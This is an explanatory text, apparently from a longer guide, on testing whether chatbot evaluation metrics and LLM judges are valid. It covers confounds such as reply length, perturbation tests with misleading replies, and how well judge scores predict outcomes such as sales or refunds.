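*Compression, Transduction, and Creation* (2021) tested several new dialogue metrics and included reply length as a simple baseline. On Topical-Chat, where people discuss supplied facts, length had a Pearson correlation of 0.41 with ratings of how interesting a reply was and 0.33 with overall quality. On PersonaChat, where speakers play characters, the figures were 0.39 and 0.25, and none of the earlier metrics exceeded 0.18 for interest. Length correlated less with ratings of whether a reply maintained the context, at 0.25 on Topical-Chat and 0.09 on PersonaChat. In these data, length is therefore a greater threat to the validity of an engagement score than to that of a relevance score.

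*Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto, 2022) compared three trained metrics with a reply's length and perplexity. Perplexity is high when a language model assigns a text a low probability. Neither feature depends on whether the reply fits the conversation. Yet on Topical-Chat, a simple combination of the two correlated better with human ratings than any of the trained metrics. On PersonaChat, the best trained metric, USL-H, correlated at 0.50 with human ratings and 0.51 with length.

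Copied wording also distorts metrics that check whether a source document supports a chatbot's reply. In *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems*, Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues (2021) had people label about 12,000 replies as supported, unsupported or too generic to judge, then scored the same replies with word-overlap, embedding and question-answering metrics. On every metric, unsupported replies that copied long phrases from the source scored higher on average than supported replies that paraphrased it.

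A metric that relies on a shortcut, such as how much a summary copies from its source, may fail when the systems it compares no longer differ in that way. Durmus and colleagues showed this with programs that summarise news. Two trained metrics ranked about 80% of pairs of programs correctly by accuracy, and so did a simple measure of copying. Among programs that were accurate and copied little, the trained metrics were right only 38% of the time, worse than guessing. Training a new metric to ignore copying raised this to 59%.

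### Holding length fixed

Partial correlation estimates how strongly a metric and a rating would be related among replies of the same length. If m is the metric, h the human rating and l the length, it is:

partial r = (r_mh − r_ml × r_lh) / √((1 − r_ml²) × (1 − r_lh²))

Suppose the metric and the rating correlate at 0.40, length and the metric at 0.60, and length and the rating at 0.50. If length were the only link between the metric and the rating, we would expect them to correlate at 0.60 × 0.50, or 0.30. The partial correlation is:

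(0.40 − 0.30) / √(0.64 × 0.75) = 0.10 / 0.69 = 0.14

Most of the original correlation came from length. We get the same result by fitting one straight line to predict the metric from length and another to predict the rating from length, then correlating their errors.

A metric can correlate strongly with length and still pass this check. USL-H correlated with length about as strongly as with human ratings. *Compression, Transduction, and Creation* reports a correlation of 0.25 between length and ratings of overall quality on PersonaChat. If the same figure applies to the ratings used to test USL-H, the metric's partial correlation with those ratings, controlling for length, is about 0.44, not much below the original 0.50. This estimate is rough because it combines two studies that used different correlation coefficients.

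Holding length fixed can also remove differences that the score should reflect. B3 in the billing conversation is useful partly because it gives a waiting time and three steps, which make it longer. A developer should therefore report the correlation both with and without the adjustment. The formula also assumes linear relationships and adjusts only for length, so a metric that relies on fluency would still pass.

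### Four kinds of validity

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) explains how social scientists judge whether a measure is valid and applies these ideas to computer systems. It treats validity as a matter of degree that depends on several kinds of evidence. Content, convergent, discriminant and criterion validity are the most useful for chatbot scores.

Content validity is the extent to which a metric covers all the important parts of a construct and nothing else. DialogRPT, a metric trained on Reddit, has weak content validity as a measure of reply quality. It predicts how many upvotes a comment would get and how much discussion it would start, and combines these predictions with estimates of whether the comment fits the context and sounds human. *Measuring the Robustness of Reference-Free Dialogue Evaluation Systems* (Vasselli, Nohejl and Watanabe, 2025) suggests that popularity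 on Reddit may not reflect what human raters value. In a support chat, B3 can be a good reply without starting a discussion. A metric can also cover too little, as when a relevance judge compares a reply with only the customer's latest message and not the original refund request.

A metric has convergent validity if it agrees with other measures of the same construct. Correlating a metric with human ratings tests this, and is the main way researchers have justified using LLM judges. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) object in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that the ratings themselves may not be valid. They examined three papers that tested judges on the fluency ratings in SummEval, a widely used collection of news summaries. Only one paper gave its judge the definition that the human raters had used. Another wrote its own definition and the third gave none, so the correlations in those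 two papers partly compare answers to different questions.

Human preferences can also be fairly easy to predict without judging quality. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used five public collections of labels to test programs that considered only the surface form of paired texts. The programs reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a popular chatbot test. RewardBench's designers tried to remove the influence of length from their collection by never letting the preferred response be longer than the rejected one. This reversed the bias, and choosing the shorter response was right for 59.7% of pairs. High agreement with such labels is therefore weak evidence that a judge assesses quality.

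Discriminant validity requires measures of different constructs to correlate only as much as the constructs themselves do. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) mentions tests of social intelligence, whose scores correlate highly with scores on tests of mental alertness. Chatbot metrics have the same problem. *Compression, Transduction, and Creation* has separate formulas for engagement and groundedness (how well a reply uses the supplied facts). In one version, on Topical-Chat, ratings of engagement had a correlation of 0.50 with the engagement formula and 0.52 with the groundedness formula. These results give no reason to call one score "engagement" and the other "groundedness", although replies that use more facts may also be more interesting.

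LLM judges can mix up qualities even when the prompt asks about only one. *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text* (Li and Chaturvedi, 2026) gives the example of a judge that was asked to rate a summary's relevance and criticized it as disjointed, which is a matter of coherence. To measure this, Li and Chaturvedi group texts by the relevance rating people gave them, then split each group into the half whose other ratings are closest to the relevance rating and the half whose other ratings differ most from it. They pool the similar halves and the differing halves across all relevance levels, and calculate the judge's correlation with the human relevance ratings in each pool. A judge that rates by overall impression will correlate less with the human ratings in the pool where the ratings differ.

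Li and Chaturvedi asked three judges whether news summaries were consistent with their sources. The correlations differed between the two groups by 0.12 to 0.22, compared with about 0.05 for a method that checks one fact at a time. They found significant gaps in most of their tests, which also included conversations from Topical-Chat. The results improved when they deleted comments about other qualities from a judge's written reasoning and had the judge score the text again.

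A good result for one quality may not carry over to another. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) examined which summaries were hard to rate, after allowing for their quality and for how strict the raters were. The summaries that were hard for LLM judges only partly matched those that were hard for people. The LLM judges had relatively more difficulty rating consistency, while people had relatively more difficulty rating coherence.

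Criterion validity is how closely a score is related to an outcome it should reflect, such as whether the customer got a refund. The Google study tested this by comparing developers' sentiment with whether they returned to the coding assistant, and found a weak relation.

### Changing the text on purpose

Partial correlation can adjust only for features that the developer has thought to measure. A more direct test is to edit a reply and see whether its score changes as it should. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* measures invariance, the share of harmless edits that leave the judge's verdict unchanged, and sensitivity, the share of meaningful edits that change it. Both rates are needed because a judge could get perfect invariance by giving every text the same verdict, or perfect sensitivity by changing its verdict after every edit.

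The study tested seven judges on whether scientific claims went further than their evidence. With cut-offs set to keep invariance at or above 0.90, invariance averaged 0.945, but sensitivity was only 0.319. The judges were better at detecting increases in a claim's scope than increases in its certainty. The results show that a stable judge can miss most of the changes that matter, although the study did not use conversations, and a relevance judge might do better or worse.

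Whether an edit is harmless depends on the construct. The table shows how four kinds of score should respond to six edits.

| Edit | Relevance | Topical coherence | Correctness | Sentiment of the chatbot's wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the reply with one from another conversation | Falls sharply | Falls | Falls, unless the reply happens to answer the question | Depends on the new wording |
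| Replace the reply with the user's question | Falls | Stays about the same | Falls, because there is no answer | Matches the question's tone |
| Add or remove a "not" | Stays the same | Stays the same | Changes | Stays the same, unless the "not" applies to an emotional word |
| Shuffle the turns | Falls for replies that no longer fit | Falls if the subject now jumps back and forth | Stays the same for statements that don't depend on context | Stays the same on average |
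| Add a polite phrase | Stays the same | Stays the same | Stays the same | Rises |
| Add sentences with no new information | Stays the same or falls slightly | Stays about the same | Stays the same | Stays the same if the sentences are neutral |

Suppose we replace B3 in the billing conversation with the customer's own question, "So will I get my money back?" A relevance score should fall, because the customer now has no answer. But the share of the reply's content words that already appear in the context rises from about a third to 1, so it fails this test as a measure of relevance. Berlot-Attwell and Rudzicz used this share to measure acknowledgement.

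Suppose we add "Great question!" to the start of B3. VADER's score rises from about 0 to 0.66, which is correct for a measure of tone. If a developer uses the same score to measure helpfulness, the rise is an error, because the customer learns nothing more from the addition. A relevance judge that raises its score for B3 after this edit would also be wrong.

### Misleading replies and prompted judges

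Vasselli and colleagues ran tests of this kind on 100 conversations from DailyDialog, a set of short everyday dialogues, and 60 from Topical-Chat. They created as many as 20 misleading replies for each conversation. Some were the real reply with a label such as "teacher:" in front, and others were stock phrases such as "I don't know, what do you think?" The rest were either the real reply with its grammar scrambled or a repeat of something from the context, such as the previous message.

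The researchers first compared the metrics with human ratings. DialogRPT's Kendall correlation with overall quality was only 0.02 on DailyDialog and 0.18 on Topical-Chat, so they left it out of the tests with misleading replies. They kept UniEval, a trained model that answers yes-or-no questions about a reply, and several language models prompted for scores from 1 to 5.

They recorded the prompted scores in two ways. The direct method takes the number the model writes, and the weighted method averages the five possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model gives it. If a model gives 3 a probability of 0.4 and 4 a probability of 0.6, the direct score will usually be 4, while the weighted score is 3.6. The table shows each metric's correlation with human ratings on DailyDialog and how often it scored a misleading reply above the real one.

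| Metric | Correlation with overall quality | Speaker labels | Stock phrases | Broken grammar | Repeated context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniEval | 0.35 | 7% | 6% | 3% | 76% |
| Mixtral, direct | 0.51 | 32% | 6% | 10% | 43% |
| GPT-3.5, weighted | 0.49 | 1% | 4% | 3% | 39% |
| GPT-4, direct | 0.56 | 27% | 2% | 5% | 6% |
| GPT-4, weighted | 0.53 | 3% | 3% | 1% | 5% |

Mixtral with direct scores and GPT-4 with weighted scores had almost the same correlation with human ratings, but repeated context scored higher than the real reply 43% of the time with Mixtral and 5% with GPT-4. A developer who looked only at the correlations would have no reason to prefer GPT-4.

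GPT-4 did poorly on speaker labels when it gave direct scores. Vasselli and colleagues attribute this to frequent ties, which suggests that they counted a tie as a win for the misleading reply. But adding "user:" before "I was thinking about getting a soda" doesn't make the reply less relevant, so a relevance metric should score both replies equally. A tie is a mistake only if the score is also meant to reflect naturalness.

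UniEval scored repeated context above the real reply 76% of the time on DailyDialog but 4% of the time on Topical-Chat. Real replies in Topical-Chat are about three times as long as those in DailyDialog, and UniEval was trained on other conversations from Topical-Chat. Either difference could explain the gap.

The GPT-4 model in these tests dates from May 2024, and newer judge models may be less affected by the same tricks. Simple rules for altering text don't produce evasive replies like B2, so people still have to write them.

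### Predicting what happens after the conversation

A metric may pass all these tests and still be only weakly related to the result the developer wants. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared an LLM judge's ratings with sales on a Chinese matchmaking platform. The customers were parents looking for partners for their adult children, and the service cost from 469 yuan a month to 1,688 yuan a year.

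The main test used 60 conversations between customers and human sales staff, 25 that led to a payment and 35 that didn't. Only 319 of the 59,316 conversations in the company's records had led to a payment, so the researchers included far more of these than a random sample would. Claude Opus 4.6 rated each conversation from 1 to 5 on seven qualities. The table gives the Spearman correlation between each rating and payment.

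| Quality | Correlation with payment |
|---|---|
| Finding out what the customer needs | 0.37 |
| Judging when to advance or pause the sale | 0.35 |
| Empathy | 0.18 |
| Accuracy about the product and price | 0.16 |
| Handling objections | 0.14 |
| Fit with the company's brand | 0.14 |
| Remembering earlier parts of the conversation | 0.02 |
| Weighted total | 0.27 |

Only the first two correlations remained significant after the researchers corrected for testing seven qualities. Conversation length didn't explain them. Each additional point for timing was associated with 2.7 times the odds of payment, or 3.2 times after adjustment for the number of messages.

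The weighted total did worse than the two best ratings. Chen and colleagues attribute this to including qualities unrelated to payment, which is plausible, but they didn't test whether the difference was larger than chance would produce. With 60 conversations, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation with sales runs from about 0.13 to 0.57 for the rating of finding out customers' needs, and from −0.24 to 0.27 for the memory rating. Memory could therefore have a modest relation to sales in either direction. The researchers argue that memory didn't matter to customers, but nobody checked the judge's ratings, so the memory ratings may also have been inaccurate.

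The direction of cause is also uncertain, because the judge read the whole conversation, including the customer's replies. A parent who already wants to buy will answer questions readily and rarely object, which makes the seller appear good at identifying needs and timing the offer. Chen and colleagues suggest either scoring only the beginning of each conversation and checking whether those scores predict payment, or randomly assigning sales strategies.

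In an earlier pilot of 14 conversations, those that didn't reach a sale had a higher average score than those that did (2.70 compared with 2.48). This comparison is misleading because the pilot mixed human sellers with a chatbot, and the human sellers made all three sales. The researchers had chosen most of the human conversations from completed sales and the chatbot conversations for high engagement, so the pilot could not show whether higher scores went with fewer sales. The main test avoided this problem by leaving out the chatbot, so its results may not apply to chatbots.

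### Outcomes can be poor measures too

A sale doesn't show that a conversation served the customer well. Chen and colleagues report that, in a selected set of successful conversations, half of the customers later showed signs of distrust and 43% mentioned a refund. Sellers often created a sense of urgency when discussing the price, and some elderly parents bought impulsively late at night. A metric that predicts sales on this platform might therefore give high scores to conversations in which sellers pressure customers.

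Return visits have other problems. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed people from online technology communities and professional networks about the chatbots they used. Of 170 active users, 82% used more than one. People whose first chatbot was ChatGPT rated their satisfaction with it 1.34 points higher on a five-point scale than people who had come to it from a competitor. Awan and colleagues see this as a sign of habit, although people who were unhappy with their first chatbot may also have been more likely to leave it. Users also chose chatbots for their interface or on a friend's recommendation. The billing customer might also return the next day only because the refund hadn't arrived.

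One reply to this objection is to use several outcomes with different weaknesses. For the billing chatbot, a developer could compare scores with these four outcomes.

| Outcome | Why it is useful | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| The customer renews the subscription | They probably still value the service | Habit, price or forgetting to cancel |
| The customer uses the chatbot again | It may have helped before | The first problem remains unsolved |
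| The customer doesn't ask about the charge again | The problem may be solved | They gave up or contacted their bank |
| The customer receives the refund | They got what they asked for | A generous refund policy |

Suppose one score has a correlation of 0.35 with renewals but −0.10 with refunds received, while another has 0.20 with both. The first looks better if renewals are the only criterion, but it may give higher values to replies that persuade customers to stay without refunding them. The second is harder to dismiss because its correlation with refunds can't be explained by habit, as a correlation with renewals can.

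This works only if the metric can't predict all the outcomes for the same wrong reason. If patient customers have longer conversations and are also more likely to renew and to pursue their refunds, a simple message count could predict both outcomes. Jacobs and Wallach similarly warn that measures can agree because they all depend on the same flawed data. A developer should therefore check whether the metric still predicts each outcome when conversation length is held fixed.

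Outcomes can also help show whether a metric measures its intended construct rather than a different one. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) describes a test of whether a measure predicts outcomes related to its own construct better than outcomes related to another. For example, a relevance score for a reply should be better at predicting whether the customer repeats the question than whether they write "thanks", which may only reflect politeness. There is no agreed rule for how large the difference must be, so the developer should choose a minimum before looking at the results.
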